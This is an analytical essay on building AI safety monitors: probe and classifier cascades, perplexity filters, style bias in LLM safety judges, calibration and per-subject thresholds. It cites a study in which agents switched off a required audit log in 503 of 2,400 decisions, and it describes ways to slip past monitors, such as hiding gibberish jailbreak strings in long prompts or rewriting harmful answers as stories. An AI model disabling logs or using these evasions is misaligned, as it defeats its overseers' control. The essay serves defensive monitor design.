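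The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, numbers that represent the text so far. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get the log-odds that the exchange is harmful. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

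The labels used in training describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge an answer before it is complete. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin identically. Ordinary training would push the probe towards scoring that shared beginning at 50%, even though it is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight in training to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could score a harmless beginning as harmless with almost no penalty. They also averaged the log-odds over 16 tokens, which stops a single odd word from triggering a flag.

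In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates those above a threshold, about 5.5% of traffic. A classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, then reads the escalated exchange. The final score is

*z* = 0.55 · *z*_probe + 0.45 · *z*_classifier,

where each *z* is the log-odds of harm. Suppose the probe puts the probability of harm at 0.70 and the classifier puts it at 0.10. Their log-odds are about 0.85 and −2.20, so *z* is about −0.52, which corresponds to a probability of 0.37. With an illustrative cut-off of 0.5, the exchange would continue. If the probe had given 0.99 instead, the combined probability would be 0.82 and the system would block. The classifier can thus overrule a mildly suspicious probe, but a very confident probe can still decide the case.

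Both terms are alignment signals, and neither measures writing quality. The results therefore support combining two checks of the same policy but provide no evidence for adding a quality score to an alignment score.

The probe escalated 5.5% of requests, and the system refused about one in 110 of those, or 0.05% of all requests. A monitor that blocked every request the probe escalated would have refused the full 5.5%.

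### Why the probe and the classifier work well together

Before building the final system, Cunningham and colleagues compared combinations of checkers on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people who test safeguards by attacking them, sought dangerous information. They set each checker or combination to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The probe alone missed about 1.4% of successful attacks, almost matching the Haiku classifier, and the two together did much better than either alone. Combining the Haiku classifier with the smaller external classifier helped only modestly, although it took more compute than adding the probe.

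To explain this, the team used Spearman rank correlation to measure how similarly each pair of checkers ranked the attempts. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two external classifiers. This fits the algebra above, since a second checker helps most when it makes different mistakes. The probe learned from the same kind of data as the external classifiers, but it used the guarded model's activations instead of reading the text separately.

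However, a rank correlation includes the cases that both checkers judge correctly, so it doesn't directly measure shared errors. Two excellent checkers might rank cases very similarly and still make their few mistakes on different ones. The combination's lower miss rate is more direct evidence that the two checkers miss different attacks. The correlation also comes from attempted attacks, so it can't show whether the checkers raise false alarms on the same harmless requests. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, which is one reason not to let it block requests on its own.

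In the offline comparison, the team also chose the weights for each pair that gave the fewest successful attacks on the test set itself, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. The effect is probably small for the probe paired with the Haiku classifier, because equal weights did almost as well as the tuned ones.

### Comparing the four systems

The team also tested each of the four systems with live red-teaming, offering maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

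| System | Relative computing cost | Requests refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) |

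The counts and rates are from Cunningham and colleagues. The intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming independent attempts, and all four overlap. If the final system were as vulnerable as the previous generation, a split at least as favourable to it as 1 against 13 would occur about 15% of the time, given the number of attempts on each. The final system had the lowest observed vulnerability rate, as the paper states, but one vulnerability is too few to show that it is more robust than the other three.

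There is somewhat stronger evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps. The three systems that do so had a total of 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the previous generation. If attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large in their favour less than 5% of the time. But one person may send thousands of variations on an idea, so the true uncertainty is greater.

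The tests also differed in ways that could affect the rates. The four systems guarded three different models, and the team replaced half of the eight questions before testing the two cascades. It also stopped charging attempts against participants' credits. If people then sent more attempts for each idea, the rate per attempt would fall even if the system had not improved. Other changes, such as larger rewards and sample questions with grading criteria, could have raised the rate.

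No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, an attack that worked on all eight questions, against either cascade. But expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. So failing to find one in a bounty programme is weak evidence that none exists.

The refusal rates, like the share of Fable 5 sessions that triggered a safeguard, include correct refusals, so they are not false-positive rates. The final system refuses 0.05% of requests, or 500 in every million. Its precision is 20% if 400 of those 500 are harmless and 90% if 50 are. Harmless refusals can't exceed 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic's summary, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which the paper does not establish.

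The summary also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate from the original system. That figure uses the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for the first Constitutional Classifiers as its baseline. The previous-generation system in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison refused only 0.073%, and against that baseline the drop is about 32%. The two baselines were measured on different implementations and different traffic, so neither percentage isolates the effect of the new design.

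In the table, the final system refused more requests than the two-stage cascade, 0.050% against 0.036%. Its clearest advantage is that it uses about an eighth as much computation. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation when guarding Claude Opus 4. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents the two-stage cascade as the production system, so readers may also see 0.036% given as the headline result.

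### Google's two thresholds for Gemini

Anthropic's probe can only escalate an exchange. Google's cascade also lets the probe block a request without a second opinion. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, also published in January, tested it on requests for help with cyberattacks. The monitor reads only the user's input. If *p* is the probe's score for suspicion, the rule is:

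- allow the request if *p* ≤ *τ*₁;
- ask a language model to decide if *τ*₁ < *p* < *τ*₂;
- block the request if *p* ≥ *τ*₂.

This saves money on requests with very low or very high scores, because the language model checks only those in the middle band. However, a harmless request with a very high score gets no second check. Anthropic's design sends that request to the classifier, which might still clear it.

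To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a cascade that sends every request to the language model. They then move requests to the probe, working inward from its highest and lowest scores, where it is clearest. They first take requests from whichever end adds less error for each language model call avoided. Sometimes the total error falls, because the probe is right about a request that the language model gets wrong.

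"Error" here is a weighted average of three rates: the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic (weight 50), the miss rate (weight 5), and the false-positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks (weight 2). Weighting ordinary false positives ten times as heavily as misses is consistent with Anthropic's view that a miss is far worse, because the weights apply to rates and harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the ratio of 50 to 5 implies that a single miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a single false positive on ordinary traffic.

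The table compares the team's selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to spot attacks. Each checker works alone here.

| Test set | Error measured | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False positives | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long requests | False positives | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False positives | 6.71% | 14.09% |
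| Harmless security conversations | False positives | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attack requests | Misses | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long attack requests | Misses | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Misses | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Machine-written jailbreaks | Misses | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Flash had the lower weighted error, 2.04% against 2.64%, but neither checker was better on every measure. The probe wrongly flagged fewer security questions and missed fewer known jailbreaks, while Flash was better at following a conversation and recognizing new jailbreaks. This suggests that they make different mistakes, although confirming it would require counting the errors they share. Some of the differences are also based on few cases. The percentages for harmless security conversations are consistent with a test set of 61, of which the probe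 would have wrongly flagged 7 and Flash 12.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.7% is high for a monitor that blocks requests on its own. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, and the probe performs as it did on short requests, both ordinary and attack, only about 1.3% of its flags will be correct. For Flash, with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, about 3% would be correct.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper says in one place that the best version passed 8% of requests to Flash, and in another that it passed about 3%. A cost of one-fiftieth would imply about 2% if all requests cost the same to check, so the cost figure may describe a different pair of thresholds.

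The saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. The error bars are wide, and those for most versions of the cascade overlap. Kramár and colleagues also drew their curve of cost against error by plotting test-data results for many thresholds. They consider this acceptable because they varied only one parameter, but picking the lowest point on such a curve still tends to make the cascade look better than it is.

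On that curve, consulting the language model more often reduced the error at first, then increased it. Flash was better than the probe overall, but not on requests where the probe was already confident. The middle band therefore has to cover the cases where the second checker is more likely to be right, and widening it further can make the monitor both more expensive and less accurate.

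## What fluency reveals about violations, and how it misleads judges

A cascade collects new evidence about E, the harmless technical answer, while a weighted sum relies on the quality score. By the likelihood-ratio argument, that score is evidence only if violations and harmless texts with the same alignment score differ in quality. The most direct test of whether they differ comes from research that used perplexity alone to detect attacks. Perplexity is a substitute for a fluency score that takes little compute.

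### How perplexity works

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) · Σ ln P(token *t* | earlier tokens) ),

which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, their geometric mean is about 0.35, and the perplexity is about 2.8. The model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among three equally likely tokens each time. If every token had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 1,000.

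Ordinary prose has low perplexity because it follows patterns that the model learned in training. Some automated attacks add to a harmful request a string of tokens that an optimizer picks for their effect on the target model, whether or not they make sense together. The string usually looks like random fragments, each improbable after the one before. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites an earlier study in which nearly 90% of the strings from one such optimizer had a perplexity above 1,000.

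A long prompt can hide a short string of gibberish. If 180 tokens of normal text have a perplexity of 10 and 20 tokens of gibberish have a perplexity of 1,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 16. Some filters therefore also measure perplexity in short windows and flag the prompt if any window scores too high.

### What perplexity filters catch and miss

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a plain and a windowed perplexity filter on five small open models. The windowed filter caught every prompt the optimizer produced, while the plain filter missed 1% of them on one model and none on the other four. Also optimizing the prompts for low perplexity tended to weaken the attack, though this result depends on the optimizers available in 2023.

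The filters also flagged many ordinary instructions, on average 6.3% for the plain filter and 8.9% for the windowed one. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.1%, depending on which model calculated the perplexity. If one prompt in 10,000 contained an attack of this kind and the windowed filter caught them all, only about 0.1% of its flags would be correct. Jain and colleagues considered the false positive rates far too high for a filter that discards prompts, but suggested that filtering could still help decide which prompts need other defences.

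Their choice of threshold also shows that such a filter cannot catch plainly worded harmful prompts. They set it at the highest perplexity in a collection of these prompts, so every one passed by design.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) attribute the false positives to harmless content that is naturally hard to predict, such as code, links and mathematics. They conclude that one threshold and one window size may not suit every topic. The filter did much better in one test on emails, a narrower kind of traffic. It caught 81% of the optimizer-made attacks without flagging any harmless emails, but it did poorly against attacks written in readable language.

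E's quality score of 0.90 reflects how useful the answer is. If E contains code or equations, a quality score based on perplexity could be much lower, and adding that lower score to the alignment score would make E more likely to be blocked.

In their August 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues found that a perplexity filter raised no alarms at any of five thresholds in 3,000 records of fluent harmful prompts.

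Fluency can thus detect text that hardly anyone would write on purpose, but it can't detect harm in good prose. Very high perplexity is a reason to send a prompt to a stronger checker, but ordinary perplexity is very weak evidence that the prompt is safe. A constant weight on *q* is a poor fit because it also counts a small improvement in already readable prose as evidence. The gibberish is also in the request. If the attack works, the model's answer may be perfectly fluent, so a quality score for the answer would not reveal the attack.

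### Surface features that change safety verdicts

The alignment score may itself depend on how a text is written, especially if an LLM judge assigns the score. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared judges' preferences between answers in different languages with the difference in the answers' log perplexity. The correlation was about −0.3 to −0.4, so the judges slightly favored the more predictable text. The experiment used correct and incorrect answers and did not test safety.

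In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 LLM judges of safety on 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and three other subjects. They made five changes that should not affect which answer is safer: adding an apology at the start, adding an invented source, adding a closing offer of further help, rewording the answer at greater length, and swapping the order of the two answers.

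The researchers ran two tests. In the first, a judge compared an answer with its own altered copy, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons the altered copy won minus the percentage it lost. In the second, the judge compared answers from two different models. They then altered all of one model's answers and measured by how many percentage points its win rate changed. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the 11 judges. For order, a positive number means a preference for the answer shown first.

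| Change | Net preference against its own copy | Change in win rate between models |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Invented source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Longer wording | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Offer of further help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |
| Order of the answers | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |

The apology had the largest effect in the first test. Nine of the 11 judges preferred the apologetic copy by at least 39 points, even though the rest of the answer was the same. Refusals often begin with an apology, so the judges may have learned to associate apologies with safety. The effect was smaller when the answers came from different models and differed in other ways, but it was still enough to change which of two similar models looked safer.

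Several judges preferred the shorter version in the first test, and longer wording changed win rates by no more than two points in the second. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant note that the longer answers in earlier studies of length bias often contained more information, whereas theirs kept the same meaning.

Judges that agree well with human raters can still be swayed by these changes. An apology strongly swayed the larger GPT-4 models, which were among the judges that agreed best with people. A judge can agree with human labels because it recognizes harm or because safe answers in the test set tend to contain apologies, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

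Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried panels that decided by majority vote. The best panel had three judges, chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. It was much less sensitive than most individual judges, but apologies and the order of the answers still affected it. They picked the judges using results from the same tests, so the panel's advantage could be smaller on new data.

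### From preferences to missed violations

A second experiment is more relevant to live monitors, which usually judge one text at a time. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as a list, a news report and a story. Human annotators labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time. Four safety judges classified every version.

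Lists made little difference. The table gives the results for the story versions.

| Judge | Violations missed: original | Violations missed: story | False positives: original | False positives: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three of the judges became more lenient towards both harmful and harmless answers, while Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. For those three, the story style acted partly like a looser threshold. An operator could compensate by tightening the threshold, but only for text in that style. There were only 50 harmful answers, so each one counts for two percentage points and the smaller differences are uncertain.

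Rewriting an answer can slightly change its content. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this by leaving each answer unchanged and adding a fixed piece of text before or after it. They used 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals, nine added texts and eight judges, including a simple keyword rule. For each combination, they measured how often a correct verdict became wrong. They compared this flip rate with how often the judge's verdict changed when they reran it on the same input.

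Added text rarely changed most judges' verdicts, but two judges had serious weaknesses. One added text flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, although the model's verdict changed on only 0.5% of inputs when they were simply repeated. A different text flipped 12.3% of the correct "unsafe" verdicts from Llama Guard 4, a classifier that companies can use as a live filter. The flip rate for another guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, never exceeded 1.2%, which was below its rate of random changes. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, its flip rate fell only to 18.2%.

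The largest effects came from texts that also made a new claim, for example about the purpose of the answer, so they arguably changed more than style. Texts that changed only the tone flipped about 2% of correct verdicts on the two vulnerable judges, and there was no conclusive evidence that any one of them made those judges more lenient. Style could also make a judge stricter, as when one tone-only text led Llama Guard 4 to catch 16 harmful answers it had previously missed.

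GPT-4o-mini's worst flip rate was 19.9%, even though its original grading prompt included an instruction to judge content and not tone. With a shorter prompt to check the answer only for specific, usable harmful content, the rate fell to 1.7%. An operator can therefore remove much of this weakness by changing the prompt, without replacing the model or adding a quality score.

### When judges disagree with one another

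The May 2026 study *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, by Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, suggests that judges' errors in response to style are not uniform, so builders may not be able to measure one small error and correct for it in every judge. Six LLM judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it was safe, refused or gave warnings. One set of 300 prompts asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. The other set had 56 prompts about overt harms such as violence and crime.

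The study reports both raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters when one label dominates. If two judges each label a random 98% of answers safe, they will agree on about 96% of all answers, but their alpha will be near 0. The table gives the agreement among the six judges on the English answers.

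| Question | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Overt harm: raw agreement | Overt harm: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain itself? | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

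The judges mostly agreed on whether answers to prompts about overt harm, such as violence or crime, were safe, but their safety verdicts on advice agreed no better than chance. Translating the material did not change this. Alpha for the safety of advice stayed just below zero in all six languages, while alpha for overt harm ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French.

To test the effect of style, Vishnubhotla and colleagues had a model rewrite each advice answer in ten ways, varying its confidence, formality, structure and length. They then checked whether each judge gave every version the same safety verdict. Command A did so about 98% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.08. It called nearly everything safe, and when it called one version unsafe, it usually called the others safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict only 85% of the time but had an alpha of 0.65, the highest of the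 six judges.

Some of this inconsistency may be reasonable. Cautious financial advice can be safer than the same advice given very confidently, so some rewrites changed how safe the answer was. The study also had no human labels, so it measures consistency but can't show which judge was right.

Judges disagree partly about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the English advice answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. Judges may not follow a written policy meant to settle this. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they were unlikely to change their evaluations when the context or the definition of safety differed from what they already treated as safe.

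This limits what a panel of judges can do. A second judge is less useful when its errors correlate with the first's, but low correlation doesn't by itself make it useful. If the judges apply different policies, a vote favours the policy most common on the panel, which may not be the one the operator wanted.

### Counting polish twice

A simple model shows what style bias does to a fused score. Let *c* be the alignment score a text would get for its content alone, and suppose the scorer also rewards polish:

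*a* = *c* + *k*(*q* − 0.5).

The constant *k* measures the bias. At *k* = 0.2, raising a text's quality score from 0.40 to 0.90 raises its alignment score by 0.10, even though the content stays the same.

Putting this into the weighted sum *S* = *w*·*q* + (1 − *w*)·*a* gives, apart from a constant,

*S* = (1 − *w*)·*c* + [*w* + (1 − *w*)·*k*]·*q*.

Polish now counts twice, through *q* and through *a*. The bias raises the amount of content that an extra 0.10 of quality offsets from 0.10 × *w*/(1 − *w*) to 0.10 × [*w*/(1 − *w*) + *k*]. A builder who chooses *w* = 0.2 expects 0.10 of quality to offset 0.025 of content, but at *k* = 0.2 it offsets 0.045, nearly twice as much.

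Leaving *q* out of the rule removes its direct effect on the decision, but polish still raises the alignment score. Suppose a violation has a content score of 0.45 and a quality score of 0.90. At *k* = 0.2, its alignment score is 0.53, so it passes a threshold of 0.5. It also passes a gate with the same threshold. The product *q* · *a* counts polish twice, as the weighted sum does. In a cascade, the bias can keep a well-written violation out of the doubtful band, so it never reaches the stronger checker.

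If the bias is stable, the right correction is to lower the scores of polished texts, as in the earlier example of a classifier that scores clumsy texts too low. Weights fitted to accurate labels could therefore give *q* a negative coefficient.

The experiments do not show that such a stable bias exists. They tested apologies, invented sources and story style, which are not the same as fluency, and some of these raised one judge's scores while lowering another's. None of the safety studies compared clumsy and polished versions of the same violation. Builders therefore have to measure the risk of double counting for their own scorer.

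### Testing a scorer for style bias

Builders can test whether style affects *a* by keeping the content fixed, varying the style and measuring the change in *a*. They can start with texts that people have labelled as violations or harmless, including plenty with alignment scores near the threshold, where a small shift changes the decision. They then write a clumsy and a polished version of each. As Eiras and colleagues did, they should have people label the new versions without seeing the original labels, and discard any pair whose labels differ. Zhou and colleagues added fixed text around an unchanged answer, which avoids the risk that rewriting the answer changes its correct label but doesn't test the fluency of the answer itself.

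The scorer's instructions must stay the same throughout. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of a grading prompt on one judge and found that the wording alone changed the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points. A shift that large would hide most effects of style. Builders should also score each text several times to measure how much *a* varies when nothing has changed.

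Each pair then gives an estimate of *k*, the change in *a* divided by the change in *q*. Suppose polishing a violation raises its quality score from 0.35 to 0.90 and its alignment score from 0.40 to 0.51. The estimate is 0.11/0.55 = 0.2, and at a threshold of 0.5 the polished version would pass. An average over all pairs can hide such cases, because a rise for some texts can cancel a fall for others. Builders should report results for violations and harmless texts separately and count the decisions that change in each direction.

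A scorer that gave every text 0.7 would pass this test, since style would never affect its score, so the result is informative only alongside the scorer's recall and false-positive rate on the same texts. If *a* still rises with polish after the builders tighten the grading prompt or retrain the classifier, a positive weight on *q* will add to the bias.

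## Whether one threshold can serve all traffic

An alignment score that ignores style still needs a threshold. A monitor with one threshold for all traffic treats a score of 0.45 the same way whether it comes from a technical answer, like E, or a reply about holiday plans. This is reasonable only if the score indicates the same risk in both cases and a mistake does about as much harm in both.

### Rare violations

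Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 are violations. With a recall of 95%, it catches 950 of them, and with a false-positive rate of 1%, it also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless exchanges. Its precision is 950/10,940, or about 9%. With the same recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it blocks only about 500 harmless exchanges, and its precision is about 66%.

In general,

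precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*),

where π is the base rate, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. If half of the exchanges were violations, the first monitor would have a precision of 99%. A precision figure from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to live traffic.

An operator can reduce false alarms by lowering the alignment threshold, so that the monitor blocks only texts with very low scores. This can't raise recall, because the monitor would have blocked all of those texts at the old threshold too. Recall falls if any violation has a score between the two thresholds.

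How far recall falls depends on how much the scores of violations and harmless texts overlap. Suppose the log-odds of the scores follow a normal distribution in each group, with the same variance, as logistic calibration assumes. Lowering the first monitor's false-positive rate from 1% to 0.05% then reduces its recall from 95% to about 75% and gives a precision of about 60%. This monitor has an AUROC of 0.9975, so even a nearly perfect ranking leaves a substantial tradeoff between recall and false positives. The builders would need a better classifier to get 66% precision at 95% recall.

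Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers show how much a better classifier can help. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave human attackers a prototype that prioritized robustness and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. They then described more kinds of harmless content in the constitution, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. With these methods and the same policy on harmful content, the false-positive rate was about 1.7%, and fewer of a sample of the recorded attacks succeeded. The comparison may overstate the gain in robustness, because the attackers had designed those attacks against the prototype.

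### Ranking and calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a scorer halves every probability it gives, its AUROC stays the same, but a text that had a 90% chance of being a violation now appears to have a 45% chance. Calibration measures whether the probabilities match how often violations occur. When a well-calibrated scorer gives texts a 20% chance of being violations, about 20% of them are.

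Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a scorer is from this ideal. Researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own verdict, and calculate

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) · |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|.

Here *n*_b is the number of predictions in bin *b*, *N* is the total, acc(*b*) is the share of correct verdicts in the bin and conf(*b*) is the average confidence. Suppose one bin has 800 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.95, and 90% are correct, while another has 200 with an average confidence of 0.70, and 55% are correct. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07.

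A low ECE is weak evidence when violations are rare. In the million exchanges above, a scorer that gave every exchange a 0.1% chance of being a violation would have an ECE of zero, but it could not distinguish violations from other exchanges. Violations also make up only a thousandth of the total, so a scorer could be badly wrong about all of them with little effect on its ECE.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to improve calibration. If *z* is the log-odds that a text is a violation, the corrected probability is

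*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)).

Builders divide every log-odds by the temperature *T*, a single positive number they choose to make the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. A temperature above 1 moves an overconfident scorer's probabilities toward 50%. At *T* = 2, for example, a log-odds of 3 becomes 1.5, and the probability falls from 95% to 82%. The ranking doesn't change, so an operator who converts the old threshold in the same way gets exactly the same decisions.

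*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, July 2026) shows how much the shape of the scores can matter. Na built ResponseGuard, which reads a request, an answer and any accompanying image in one pass and outputs the probability that the answer is harmful. Na compared it with a guard that writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. On harmful answers, ResponseGuard had an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 77.3 out of 100, and the reasoning guard had almost the same, 76.6.

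ResponseGuard had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which fell to 1.5% after its scores were rescaled with a single temperature. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of scores were 0 or 1. An operator who wants to block no more than 1% of harmless texts has to let some flagged texts through, but can't use tied scores to choose which ones. Under that limit, the reasoning guard's recall fell to about a tenth of its original value.

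Temperature scaling cannot separate tied scores. Running the reasoning guard several times and averaging its verdicts would probably not help much either, because a fresh chain of reasoning changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text. Na's experiment shows the problem with tied scores, but it tested only one reasoning guard, and Na does not report ResponseGuard's recall under the same 1% limit.

### The same threshold in different subjects

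A monitor can be accurate on average and still perform badly on one subject. Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers for chemical-weapons content on several kinds of harmless chemistry.

| Test material | Effect of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Users' chemistry conversations | 3.4% blocked, beyond the model's own refusals |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% wrongly flagged |
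| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% wrongly flagged |

The classifiers wrongly flagged the graduate-level GPQA questions about 17 times as often as the easier MMLU ones. The team had chosen thresholds that caught the largest share of attacks while keeping false positives below fixed limits on WildChat conversations and on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. It set no separate limit for advanced chemistry questions. If one exchange in 1,000 were such a question, blocking 26% of them would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, so the problem would be hard to see in the average.

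Larger classifiers may help. At the same level of robustness, they generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the errors came mainly from the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult material, which should improve as models do.

The performance of other guards also varies by subject. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 examples from eight domains, including finance, law and computer code. The examples were derived from over 150 published policies, and each unsafe text was paired with a safe one on the same topic. The table gives recall, then the false-positive rate, for three of the guards. The recall figures come from the study, and the false-positive rates are approximate, calculated from its F1 scores by assuming equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts.

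| Subject | WildGuard | Granite Guardian 3B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 90% and 81% | 88% and 37% | 3% and 10% |
| Finance | 77% and 1% | 86% and 4% | 61% and 47% |
| Law | 64% and 3% | 74% and 11% | 66% and 67% |
| Code generation | 50% and 33% | 55% and 17% | 29% and 20% |
| Cybersecurity | 86% and 29% | 90% and 22% | 76% and 6% |

On data protection, WildGuard caught 90% of violations but also flagged about four in five safe texts. In finance, it caught 77% of violations and flagged only about 1% of safe texts. Performance also varied within a domain. On Instagram's policies, the guards' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity.

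Kang and colleagues report that guards often lean towards missing violations. On social media, the guards' average precision was 0.701 and their recall only 0.479. These averages include some guards that flagged almost nothing, so they don't describe every guard, as WildGuard's results on data protection show.

Whether a guard flags too much or too little also depends on how common violations are, so a guard that flags too little in a balanced test can flag far too much in use. A guard with that precision and recall on balanced data would flag about 20% of safe texts. It would raise about 68 flags for every 100 violations in the balanced test, but about 205 flags for every violation if one text in 1,000 were a violation. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms, because Kang and colleagues wrote the safe examples to resemble violations.

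Monitors of AI agents have the same difficulty. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) tested whether monitors could warn that an agent was about to break a rule. In one task, agents working on software were required to keep an audit log on but switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. In the other, agents could approve requests such as refunds only after an identity check, and none of 1,800 decisions broke the rule.

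One monitor scored how likely the agent was to take a specified action. When it flagged as many decisions as there were violations, its precision was 0.96 on the first task but 0.34 on the two tasks together. Most of the additional false alarms must have come from the second task, presumably because an agent that was likely to approve a request usually had good reason to. Pooling the tasks does not always lower precision. GPT-6 Astra, which had the written policy and estimated the chance of a violation, had a precision of 0.72 both on the first task and on the two together.

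GPT-6 Astra failed in another way. Chidichimo set its threshold on episodes with neutral instructions, aiming for a precision of at least 0.95, then applied it to episodes in which the agents faced incentives or pressure. Astra caught 1% of the violations there, although its AUROC across all decisions was 0.96. The 95% interval for its recall was 0.01 to 0.72, so the result depended heavily on which episodes were used to set the threshold.

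### Separate thresholds, review and recalibration

The most direct remedy is a separate threshold for each subject. If harmless technical answers often score about 0.45, an operator could set the threshold at 0.3 for technical material and keep it at 0.5 elsewhere. E would then pass, but so would any technical violation that scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The operator therefore needs labelled technical violations as well as harmless technical texts.

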